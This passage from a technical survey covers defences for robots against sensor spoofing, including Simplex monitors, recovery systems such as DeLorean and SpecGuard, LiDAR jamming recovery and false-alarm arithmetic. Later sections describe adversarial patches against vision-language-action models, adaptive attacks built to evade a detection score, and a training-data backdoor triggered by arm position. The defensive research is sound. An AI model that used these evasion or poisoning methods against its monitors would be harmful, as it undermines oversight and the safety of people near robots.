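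Feng and colleagues suggest judging how controllable a robot is by how often it satisfies such conditions and how quickly its hardware interlocks respond. An interlock is a mechanism that blocks a dangerous action whatever the software commands. On the delivery robot, a pressed bumper could open a switch that cuts power to the motors, even if the main computer has crashed. A separate circuit in the motor drive could limit the speed. Cutting the power works for a robot on level pavement, but it would make a drone fall.

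Speed limits reduce harm because the energy of a collision rises with the square of the speed. A 40-kilogram robot carries 80 joules of kinetic energy at 2 m/s but 5 at 0.5 m/s. For robots that work beside people, the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 lists how much force, pressure and energy a human body can tolerate.

### When the monitor uses the same false reading

A monitor with a false input can apply its rule correctly and still approve a dangerous action. Suppose an attacker shifts the delivery robot's position estimate 2 metres away from the kerb. When the robot reaches the kerb, the computed h is still 2 metres, so the barrier function allows 1 m/s and the robot drives into the road. A Simplex monitor that used the same estimate would fail in the same way.

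The monitor therefore needs at least one sensor of its own, with separate wiring and power filtering, whose readings don't pass through the main fusion software. Ideally, this sensor measures the danger directly. A downward-facing distance sensor can detect the drop at a kerb without using the robot's position on a map. An ultrasonic sensor can detect a wall ahead, and sensors on the wheels can measure speed. An attacker would then have to deceive the main system and the monitor's sensors at the same time. A bumper switch is probably the hardest of these to deceive from a distance, but it reacts only on contact.

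None of these sensors can detect whether the robot is going to the right place. The robot could stay within every limit on speed and force and still carry a customer's medicine to the attacker's door. To keep the attacker from taking the medicine, the parcel compartment needs its own lock, which opens only when the customer proves who they are.

### Replacing the suspect sensor

Once a residual test raises an alarm, the robot can try to continue without the false sensor. Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks*, describe a system called DeLorean that works as follows:

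1. During normal operation, it saves the vehicle's estimated state in windows of 15 to 18.5 seconds, depending on the vehicle.
2. After an alarm, it discards the current window, which may contain false data, and keeps the one before.
3. It looks at how much each quantity, such as height or heading, has changed over the last four time steps. If the changes are unusually large, it marks the sensor that measures that quantity as attacked.
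4. It predicts the missing quantity from the last trusted state, the commands issued since then and a model of the vehicle's motion. It keeps using the other sensors.

In simulation, the researchers compared DeLorean with a method that treats every sensor as compromised after an alarm, and with PID-Piper, which uses a learned model to correct the vehicle's commands. The table shows how often the vehicle completed its mission.

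| Types of sensor attacked | DeLorean | Distrust every sensor | PID-Piper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 84% | 20% |
| 3 | 100% | 84% | 0% |
| 4 | 88% | 82% | 0% |
| 5 | 82% | 82% | 0% |

In tests on four real drones and ground vehicles, DeLorean always succeeded against attacks on up to three types of sensor and succeeded 80% to 90% of the time against attacks on four or five, and none of the vehicles crashed.

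These results come from easy conditions. A mission counted as successful if the vehicle finished within 10 metres of its destination, so the delivery robot could succeed even if it stopped on the far side of the street. The routes had no obstacles, each mission began without an attack, and the researchers added the false readings in software.

An attacker who knows about the saved windows can try to corrupt them with an error small enough to avoid an alarm. In tests on a simulated drone, a slowly growing error and an intermittent one both got into the saved data, after pushing the drone 3.3 and 2.1 metres off course. DeLorean still recovered in both examples.

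### How long a prediction stays usable

Without the sensor's corrections, the prediction gets steadily worse. In the worst case, its position error after t seconds is:

E(t) = e₀ + eᵥt + ½eₐt²

Here e₀ is the initial position error, eᵥ the speed error and eₐ the acceleration error. Suppose these are 0.1 metres, 0.05 m/s and 0.01 m/s² for the delivery robot, and it can tolerate a position error of half a metre. The error reaches that limit after about 5 seconds. The robot needs 2.5 seconds to stop from 2 m/s, so it has to start braking in less than 3 seconds unless another sensor can correct the prediction.

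DeLorean's windows make this harder. They have to be long because an attack that shifted GPS positions slowly could go undetected for 15 to 18 seconds, so the last trusted state may be more than 15 seconds old when recovery begins. With the errors above, a prediction from a 15-second-old state would be off by 2 metres. Genuine wheel-speed readings would reduce this error, so recovery works much better when the attacker has falsified only one sensor.

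### Recovery among obstacles

Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman (2024), in *SpecGuard*, retested DeLorean under harder conditions. The simulated vehicles had to avoid obstacles and finish within 5 metres of their destination. DeLorean's success rate was only about 46%, and 81% of its failures ended in collisions. One reason is that DeLorean keeps using the vehicle's ordinary controller, which tends to overcorrect during an attack.

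After an alarm, SpecGuard switches to a neural network controller trained by trial and error, with rewards for obeying 12 rules, such as keeping 5 metres from obstacles and staying inside a permitted area. In 1,200 simulated missions with large false readings, SpecGuard succeeded 92% of the time and never caused a collision. Against attacks designed to avoid detection, it succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 43% for DeLorean.

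SpecGuard failed to prevent 13.5% of the rule violations that the large false readings were meant to cause. The failure rate rose to 24% when the attacker falsified GPS and the gyroscope together. With SpecGuard, a real drone recovered in 90% of its 20 missions and a real rover in all 20 of its own, using about 15% more processor time.

SpecGuard's weakness is that its fallback is a neural network, so the evidence for its safety is a good test record, which may not hold in situations its designers didn't test. The Simplex architecture can offer a guarantee because its fallback is simple enough to verify. A designer could combine the two by letting SpecGuard steer while a monitor with its own distance sensor brakes if it detects an obstacle.

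### Recovering a jammed LiDAR's echoes

The robot can't use its own motion to predict where a pedestrian will step, so prediction is a poor substitute for a LiDAR. A LiDAR normally records only the strongest peak in each direction, so if rapid false pulses have swamped it, the robot has to recover the weaker genuine echoes from the full waveform of the returning light.

In *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks*, Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026) separate genuine echoes from the attacker's pulses using the fact that many LiDARs fire several lasers at once. The attacker's wide beam reaches all the receivers with the same pattern of pulses, while genuine echoes differ because each laser hits a different point. A neural network labels each part of the waveform as background, genuine echo or attack. The system then deletes the attack and takes the strongest remaining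 peak.

Comparing several lasers is essential. In simulation with a single laser, the network recovered 68% of the points, but object-detection software scored less than 1 out of 100 on them. With four lasers at once, the network recovered 83% of the points and the score rose to 60, compared with 70 without an attack.

Yoshida and colleagues trained the network only on simulated attacks, but it still recovered 73% of hidden vehicles in driving tests at up to 30.5 km/h, using a real LiDAR that fires 96 lasers at once. A car that misses more than a quarter of hidden vehicles can't keep driving normally, and they say it should slow down or head for a safe place. They didn't measure how often the network creates "ghost" objects during driving, which could make the car brake unnecessarily.

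An adaptive attacker would need to send different pulses to different receivers. Yoshida and colleagues consider this infeasible in practice because it would take several beams, each no more than a millimetre wide, aimed at a moving LiDAR from, for example, 100 metres away. They did not test such an attack.

### The attacker who wants a stop

Some attackers only want the robot to stop, perhaps to steal its parcel or block a road. Sato and colleagues' false wall held a self-driving car in place for as long as the attack lasted. Perception Simplex could make such attacks easier, because its monitor brakes for any obstacle in the car's path that the main system has not detected. An attacker then only has to make the simpler of the two detectors register a phantom obstacle.

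Stopping can itself be dangerous. The DeLorean paper notes that a drone that lands after every alarm may come down somewhere hazardous or where the attacker can seize it. The delivery robot has the same problem if it stops on a pedestrian crossing.

| Response | When it suits | What an attacker can gain |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | An obstacle may be close, or the robot is already in a safe place | A stationary robot |
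| Slow down | Short-range sensors still work | A delay |
| Continue on other sensors | They can replace the suspect one for long enough | A chance to falsify those too |
| Ask a person | The robot can wait safely | The person's time, or approval of a dangerous action |

Slowing down is often a good compromise. At 0.5 m/s, the delivery robot can stop within 0.4 metres instead of 3, so a short-range sensor is enough to protect pedestrians. Ten seconds at that speed delays the robot by 7.5 seconds. If the robot instead stopped until an operator cleared the alarm, which took two minutes, an attacker could hold it in place all day by triggering an alarm every two minutes.

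Continuing on the unaffected sensors can keep delays short. When an attack affected one type of sensor, missions took 2.4% longer than normal with DeLorean, compared with 14.5% longer with the method that distrusts every sensor. Attacks raised the real vehicles' battery use by 14% to 22%, however, so repeated alarms could still leave a drone without enough charge to get home.

A person can resolve conflicts that the robot can't, and *Physical AI* warns that withholding necessary help to save effort can undermine safety. But an operator who sees only the falsified camera picture may approve the wrong action, so they need independent information, such as a view from another camera. People are also slow. If an attacker stops ten robots at a junction and one operator spends two minutes on each, the last robot waits 20 minutes.

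The response should therefore depend on which reading is in doubt. If the monitor's own short-range sensor reports an obstacle, the robot should brake at once. If only the GNSS position is suspect, it can slow down, finish crossing the road and continue on its other sensors until the prediction's time limit approaches. It should then stop somewhere safe and call an operator.

The tests of DeLorean and SpecGuard measured delays from attacks meant to push a vehicle off course, but not from attacks that repeatedly set off the alarm. A useful test would measure how many minutes of delay each minute of attack causes. A robot that resumes by itself when the false signal ends would lose about one minute for each minute of attack, while one that waits for an operator could lose far more.

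## Which defences are more reliable, and which cover more attacks?

Hardware defences tend to be the most reliable, but each covers only a few attacks. Learned detectors can cover almost any attack, but they guarantee nothing, and when attacks are rare, nearly all their alarms are false. Limits on the agent's actions come closest to being both reliable and broad because they work regardless of what caused the false reading, though they only reduce the harm.

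### What each defence guarantees

| Defence | What it guarantees | Main assumption | If the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter or shield | It weakens an unwanted signal by a known factor | The attacker's power is limited, and the signal lies outside the sensor's working band | The false reading grows with the attacker's power |
| Secret test in the sensor's signal | A guess passes with a known probability | The attacker learns the secret too late to copy it | Forgeries pass |
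| Authentication tag | Nobody without the key has changed the data | The key is secret, and the reading was right when the sensor tagged it | The robot accepts false data as authentic |
| Vote among sensors | The estimate stays close to the truth | Fewer than half of the sensors are false, and often far fewer | The robot may reject its genuine sensors |
| Motion model | A large, sudden error raises an alarm | The model predicts normal motion accurately | Errors build up without an alarm |
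| Certified masking | The action stays close to one chosen without the patch | There is one patch, below a set size | The certificate means nothing |
| Learned detector | Nothing beyond its test results | New data resembles the training data, and the attacker doesn't adapt | It misses attacks, raises false alarms, or both |
| Action limit | Speed, force or payment stays below a set value | The limit doesn't rely on the false reading | The robot can exceed a safe value |

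Defences that rely on secrets or keys fail all at once, whereas filters fail gradually. An attacker who can copy a LiDAR's pulse pattern quickly enough, or who has stolen a camera's key, passes every test, and the robot then gives more weight to the false data than it would have without the test.

Mathematical guarantees for detectors usually cover only attacks above a certain size. Das, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2025) prove in *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* that their detector rarely misses an attacker who uses at least a minimum amount of energy, so a slow drift could still go undetected. *OT-DETECT* (2026) derives how long a detector that adds up evidence over time needs to reach a chosen probability of catching an attack. This time grows with the alarm threshold.

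Learned detectors lack even this kind of guarantee when conditions change. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) warns that published results may not hold for four-legged robots until engineers train the detectors on recordings of such robots climbing stairs and recovering from slips.

A detector also can't use information that an earlier stage has discarded. Yoshida and colleagues note that once a flood of laser pulses has corrupted a LiDAR's point cloud, the false points are statistically indistinguishable from real ones. Their network therefore works on the full waveform.

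### Why nearly all alarms are false when attacks are rare

Suppose the delivery robot's detector checks ten camera frames a second, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and a detection rate of 99%. One five-second attack occurs in 10,000 hours of driving. In that time the detector checks 360 million frames, of which 50 are under attack. It raises about 360,000 false alarms and 49.5 true ones, so about 1 alarm in 7,300 is real.

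The general formula is Bayes' theorem:

share of alarms that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the share of frames under attack, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. When p is tiny, f matters far more than d. Perfect detection would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 1 in 7,200, while a tenfold cut in the false-alarm rate would raise it to about 1 in 730. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one frame in seven million.

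The attack rate in this example is a guess, since nobody has good figures for it. But even with an attack every 100 hours, only about 1 alarm in 74 would be real.

Computer security has had this problem for decades. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small computer network that logs a million events a day, 20 of them caused by intruders. Even if a detector caught all 20, its false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson expected the person responsible for security to learn to ignore alarms that were so often false.

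Residual tests and cross-checks have the same problem, because they also compare a score with a threshold. Urbina and colleagues' cumulative-sum test raised a false alarm about every 170 minutes, which would be about 3,500 in 10,000 hours. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* lists a LiDAR check, based on the direction of the points, that caught every attack in its test with a false-alarm rate of 0.02%. At ten scans a second, that would still be about seven false alarms an hour. Another check, Shadow-Catcher, wrongly flagged 17.5% of normal cases.

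Filters avoid the problem because they raise no alarms. Authentication tags largely avoid it too, because discarding a corrupted frame is the right response whether the cause is an attack or ordinary interference.

How much false alarms matter therefore depends on how the robot responds to them. If it stopped for two minutes at each of its 36 false alarms an hour, it would spend 72 minutes waiting for every hour of driving. Slowing to 0.5 m/s for ten seconds each time would delay it by only 4.5 minutes in total. That delay is annoying but practical, and may be worthwhile if the attack could injure someone.

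### When to wait for several alarms

If errors in successive frames are independent, requiring three alarms in a row makes false alarms much rarer. The chance of three consecutive false alarms is then one in a billion, so the robot would expect about 0.4 of these runs in 10,000 hours. It would almost certainly still catch the five-second attack.

Errors in successive frames are rarely independent, because a shadow or a dirty lens lasts more than one frame. If each false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame, the 360,000 false alarms form about 36,000 runs, and 81% of those last at least three frames. The robot would still have about 29,000 false events for one real attack.

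Published results also vary in how much using earlier frames reduces false alarms. *LSRE* (2025) describes a learned monitor for dangerous driving situations. In 30 minutes of simulated normal driving, a filter that took earlier frames into account cut the monitor's false-alarm rate from 8.29% to 0.98%. *TRIM* (2026) describes a monitor for mistakes by an object detector. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the mistakes, using eight frames instead of one lowered the false-alarm rate only from 82.6% to 77.4%. Neither study tested attacks, but together they show that the benefit depends heavily on the kind of error.

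Waiting for three frames instead of one adds only 0.2 seconds, but an attacker who knows the rule can exploit this by keeping each burst to two frames. Zhang and colleagues cite an attack called SLAP that switches a projected image on and off in short bursts to avoid anomaly detectors. Short bursts matter most for robot models that plan several movements from a single image.

A better option is to respond only when two checks that fail for different reasons, such as a camera detector and a motion model, both raise an alarm. If each has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and their errors are independent, both will raise a false alarm in the same frame only 360 times in 10,000 hours. About 1 joint alarm in 8 would be real. But the pair catches only attacks that both checks can detect. Responding to either alarm would cover more attacks but produce roughly twice as many false alarms as a single check.

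### A joint-position check against image detectors

One of the few side-by-side tests is in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, which Jiahao Wang, Han Xu and Ming Li published in November 2026. They compared five detectors that use only images with a check that also uses proprioception, the robot's measurement of its own joint positions. The check asks whether the VLA model sees the robot's arm where the arm really is:

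1. The robot calculates the position of its wrist and gripper from its joint sensors and its known shape. It uses the camera's calibration to work out which cells of the image they should occupy.
2. It takes the features that the VLA model computed for each cell and measures how much they resemble the robot rather than the background. The resemblance is a difference between two Mahalanobis distances.
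3. It converts these values into weights πₖ that add up to 1, and calculates the score.

The score is:

D = √(Σ πₖ dₖ²)

Here dₖ is the distance from cell k to the nearest cell where the arm should be. If all the weight lies on the real arm, D is zero. If a tenth of the weight lies on a false arm ten cells away, D is √(0.1 × 10²), or about 3.2 cells.

The table gives the average AUROC over the four suites of the LIBERO benchmark. "Nearest neighbour" is the detector that measures distance from stored normal features, and "best other" is whichever of the other four image detectors scored highest on that attack. The first seven attacks are patches.

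| Attack | OpenVLA: joint check | OpenVLA: nearest neighbour | OpenVLA: best other | π0: joint check | π0: nearest neighbour | π0: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Hijack | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.954 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| UPA-RFAS | 0.999 | 0.979 | 0.929 | 0.986 | 0.998 | 0.971 |
| EDPA | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.979 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.985 |
| UMA | 0.999 | 0.958 | 0.984 | – | – | – |
| UADA | 0.998 | 0.952 | 0.951 | – | – | – |
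| UPA | 0.990 | 0.972 | 0.929 | – | – | – |
| TMA | 0.998 | 0.942 | 0.983 | – | – | – |
| Second robot arm | 0.974 | 0.781 | 0.533 | 0.950 | 0.713 | 0.621 |

The joint check has a large advantage only against the natural-looking second robot arm. On the three patches against π0, the nearest-neighbour detector did slightly better than the joint check. Wang, Xu and Li suggest that those patches are easy to recognise as unusual because they look irregular.

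The joint check combines physics and learning. It too uses the VLA model's learned features, and it needed 1,000 normal frames per suite to learn what the robot and the background look like. It adds a measurement that the image can't change.

With a fixed threshold, the check caught 97.8% of attacked frames on OpenVLA and 93.8% on π0, with false-alarm rates of 1.7% and 0.9%. At ten frames a second, a 1.7% rate produces about 610 false alarms an hour, too many for the robot to stop each time. Instead, the robot keeps running while the defence makes the model ignore the most suspicious parts of the image, a few at a time, until the score falls below the threshold. Without an attack, this changed the success rate in each suite by at most three percentage points.

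The defence raised OpenVLA's success rate under attack from 0–10% to 40–75%, depending on the attack and the task suite. The model completes only 53–78% of these tasks without an attack, so the defence recovered most of the lost performance.

The defence was also tested on a real arm running OpenVLA, which had to put a toy duck in a bowl. The arm succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without a patch, 5 of 20 with a patch, and 16 of 20 with both the patch and the defence. The check detected the attack in all 20 defended trials, but that is still compatible with a true detection rate of about 86%, and the trials covered only one task and one kind of patch.

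### Attacks on the joint-position check

Wang, Xu and Li tested two adaptive attacks, both based on the UADA patch. In one, the attacker tried to leave the features of the real arm unchanged. In the other, the attacker included the detection score D in the objective. In both cases, the patch became less harmful as the attacker put more weight on avoiding detection, until it did little more harm than a patch of random noise.

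This is better evidence than most detectors have. But both attacks started from the same published method, and the researchers ran them on one model and one suite. They didn't adapt the second-arm attack, which was already the hardest to detect.

The formula also suggests a weak point. Any cell where the arm should be has a distance of zero, so a pattern stuck to the gripper would add nothing to D if its features looked like the robot's. In tests of 50 patch positions, detection remained good close to the arm, with an AUROC of at least 0.90, but the nearest positions were one cell away, so the tests did not cover a patch on the arm itself.

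The check doesn't cover attacks that change only how the model sees other objects. If a sticker makes the model mistake a knife for a spoon, the arm is still where it should be. Wang, Xu and Li acknowledge this and argue that such attacks are harder to reuse because they require more knowledge of the task.

The check also relies on the joint sensors being accurate. *ViSTR-GP* (2025) instead relies on an overhead camera to test whether an industrial robot's reported joint positions are true. A robot could run both checks, but an attacker who falsified the picture and the joint readings so that they matched would pass both.

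Genuine joint readings can also trigger an attack. Li, Yin and colleagues describe State Backdoor, in which an attacker corrupts the training data so that the model misbehaves when the arm starts in a particular position. The arm really is in that position and the camera shows it there, so a defence that compares the joint readings with the camera image won't detect the attack.

The camera must also stay where it was during calibration. When the researchers turned the view by 5 degrees, the score distinguished the shifted camera from a correctly placed one with an AUROC of about 0.95. This helps find a camera that someone has knocked, but the robot couldn't tell an accident from an attack using the alarm alone.

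### Coverage

The next table shows the strongest effect that the evidence supports for each kind of defence, even if that effect applies to only some attacks in the row. "No effect" includes cases with no evidence of an effect. "Content defences" are certified masking, rules about whose instructions count, and plans that an agent commits to before it reads a screen.

| Attack | Filters and shields | Secret tests | Cryptography | Cross-checks | Motion model | Learned detectors | Content defences | Action limits |
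|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected sound | Prevents | No effect | No effect | Detects | Detects | Detects | No effect | Limits harm |
| Injected light | Prevents | Prevents | No effect | Detects | No effect | Detects | No effect | Limits harm |
| Injected electromagnetic signals | Prevents | Detects | Detects (on digital cables) | Detects | Detects | Detects | No effect | Limits harm |
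| False satellite signals | No effect | No effect | Detects | Detects | Detects | Detects | No effect | Limits harm |
| Altered data links | No effect | No effect | Detects | Detects | Detects | Detects | No effect | Limits harm |
| Several corrupted sensors | As above | As above | As above | Detects | Detects | Detects | No effect | Limits harm |
| Slow drift | As above | As above | As above | Detects | Limits harm | Detects | No effect | Limits harm |
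| Physical scenes | Prevents (hidden audio) | No effect | No effect | Detects | No effect | Detects | Prevents | Limits harm |
| Screen content | No effect | No effect | No effect | Detects | No effect | Detects | Prevents | Limits harm |

"As above" means the effect depends on which signal the attacker uses. A filter that keeps ultrasound out of a microphone works equally well whether or not the attacker is also deceiving the camera, and whether the false reading grows slowly or quickly. Defences that compare readings, however, get weaker in these rows. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) found that, in a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, methods relying on a Kalman filter's predictions got worse when attacks were long or affected several sensors.

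Some entries are weaker than they look. Cryptography detects forged Galileo messages but not a relay of genuine ones. The entry for learned detectors against slow drift rests mainly on one detector for drones. Cross-checks can expose a projected image, but not an object designed to mislead the camera, LiDAR and radar models together.

Learned detectors, cross-checks and action limits all have some effect in every row, but almost every row needs a different learned detector. A network trained on a phone's gyroscope can't recognise a hostile web page. Five detectors with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% each would together raise about 180 false alarms an hour, so a robot gets more false alarms with each detector it adds. A single speed limit, by contrast, reduces the harm from a false GNSS position, a printed patch and a jammed LiDAR without having to recognise any of them.

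Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they matched seven families of defences to 34 kinds of attack on vehicles. Hardware defences applied only to attacks on particular sensors. Checks on the planning and control software applied to all 34, but they worked only against large or persistent errors. Cooperation between vehicles, such as comparing GPS positions with others nearby, also applied generally. But it needs other vehicles nearby, reliable communication with them and some reason to trust them, so it would not help a delivery robot alone on a street.

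### Cost, expertise and upkeep

Xiao and colleagues rated 15 defences against signal injection for the expertise they require, their cost, how much they interfere with normal use, and their upkeep. The table shows eight of them:

| Defence | Expertise | Cost | Interference with use | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-aliasing at the converter | Some training | Low | Low | Low |
| Stronger filtering | Expert | Medium | Medium | High |
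| Shielding | Some training | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Randomisation | Some training | Low | Medium | Low |
| Authentication of users or signals | Little | Low | Medium | Low |
| Encryption of sensor data | Some training | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Redundant sensors | Some training | High | High | High |
| Anomaly detection | Expert | Medium | Medium | High |

Of the 15 defences, only redundant sensors have the worst rating for cost, interference and upkeep. Adding an extra IMU to a drone, for example, means changing both the circuit board and the flight software. As a cheaper form of redundancy, Xiao and colleagues suggest putting several transducers with different resonant frequencies inside one accelerometer.

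Anomaly detection needs no extra sensor, but an expert must set it up, and it needs frequent attention afterwards. This fits the experience with learned detectors, which may need retraining. The table doesn't separate learned detectors from residual tests or dummy circuits, so it can't show which of them is easiest to maintain.

The high upkeep rating for filters is surprising, because a filter has no software to update. The rating may reflect how hard a filter is to change once new attacks appear, which Xiao and colleagues include under upkeep. The easy rating for authentication seems optimistic if it covers LiDAR pulse patterns, which required a new chip and a new laser driver in Nonaka and colleagues' prototype.

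The same systematisation marks encryption as applicable to all four kinds of signal it considers: sound, lasers, radio interference and interference through power lines. It also counts eavesdropping on a sensor as an attack, which encryption can help with, so being marked applicable doesn't mean that encryption stops false readings. Its ratings don't cover patches, other scene attacks or forged LiDAR pulses, so they can't be used to judge the cost of defending against those.

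### Why published results are hard to compare

A detector's performance can vary with the attack. In *Learning-based Detection of GPS Spoofing Attack for Quadrotors*, an older learned method had an F1 score of 0.85 against one attack and 0.72 against another on the same drone model. The study gave every method the same residuals, which made its comparison of learned and traditional tests fairer than most. Comparing scores from different studies is much less informative.

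Many results come from recorded data. For example, researchers applied a pulse-strength test to LiDAR data recorded under attack and found that it could save 73% of the points. Learned detectors have repeatedly done worse on live devices than on recordings, while filters are usually tested on physical hardware.

The comparison is also unfair because the defences have not been tested equally against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows how the defence works. Learned detectors for images and industrial plants have faced many such attacks and often failed badly. Few researchers have tried as hard to get past a resin filter over a microphone or a LiDAR's pulse-strength test. Hardware may lose some of its apparent advantage when they do, although an attacker would still have to overcome a filter's physical effect on the signal.

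Scores for single frames or moments can also hide missed attacks. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) points out that one long attack made up about 60% of the attacked moments in its test data. A detector that caught only that attack would find 60% of the attacked moments while missing every other attack. Scoring rules also affect the number of false alarms. When the researchers stopped counting alarms close to an attack as false, that number fell by 40% with the same detector.

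A monitor with a high AUROC can also raise many false alarms. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), the best monitor predicted whether a self-driving model's planned path would lead to a collision, with an AUROC of 0.90. When its threshold was low enough to catch 70% of the collisions, 63% of its alarms were false. The share of false alarms was this high even though collisions occurred in about 8% of the samples, a far higher rate than would be expected for attacks.

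Results for one component may not apply to the whole vehicle. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an attack that makes a prediction model expect a parked car to move. The attack would fail against the Apollo driving system, which makes no predictions for stationary objects. A defence against that attack might perform very well in a test of the prediction model but make no difference to Apollo.

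Defences would be easier to compare if studies measured harm. Urbina and colleagues plot undetected damage against the time between false alarms, and the same plot could be used to compare a learned detector with a motion model. For a delivery robot, the damage might be measured in metres off course. The plot would also work for filters and action limits, which reduce the damage without adding alarms.

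The tests would also have to be much longer. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* used 150 recorded scenes, about 50 minutes of driving. A detector that raised no false alarms in 50 minutes could still raise up to 3.6 an hour, at the 95% confidence level. To show that it raises a false alarm less than once per 10,000 hours, testers would need about 30,000 hours of driving without one.
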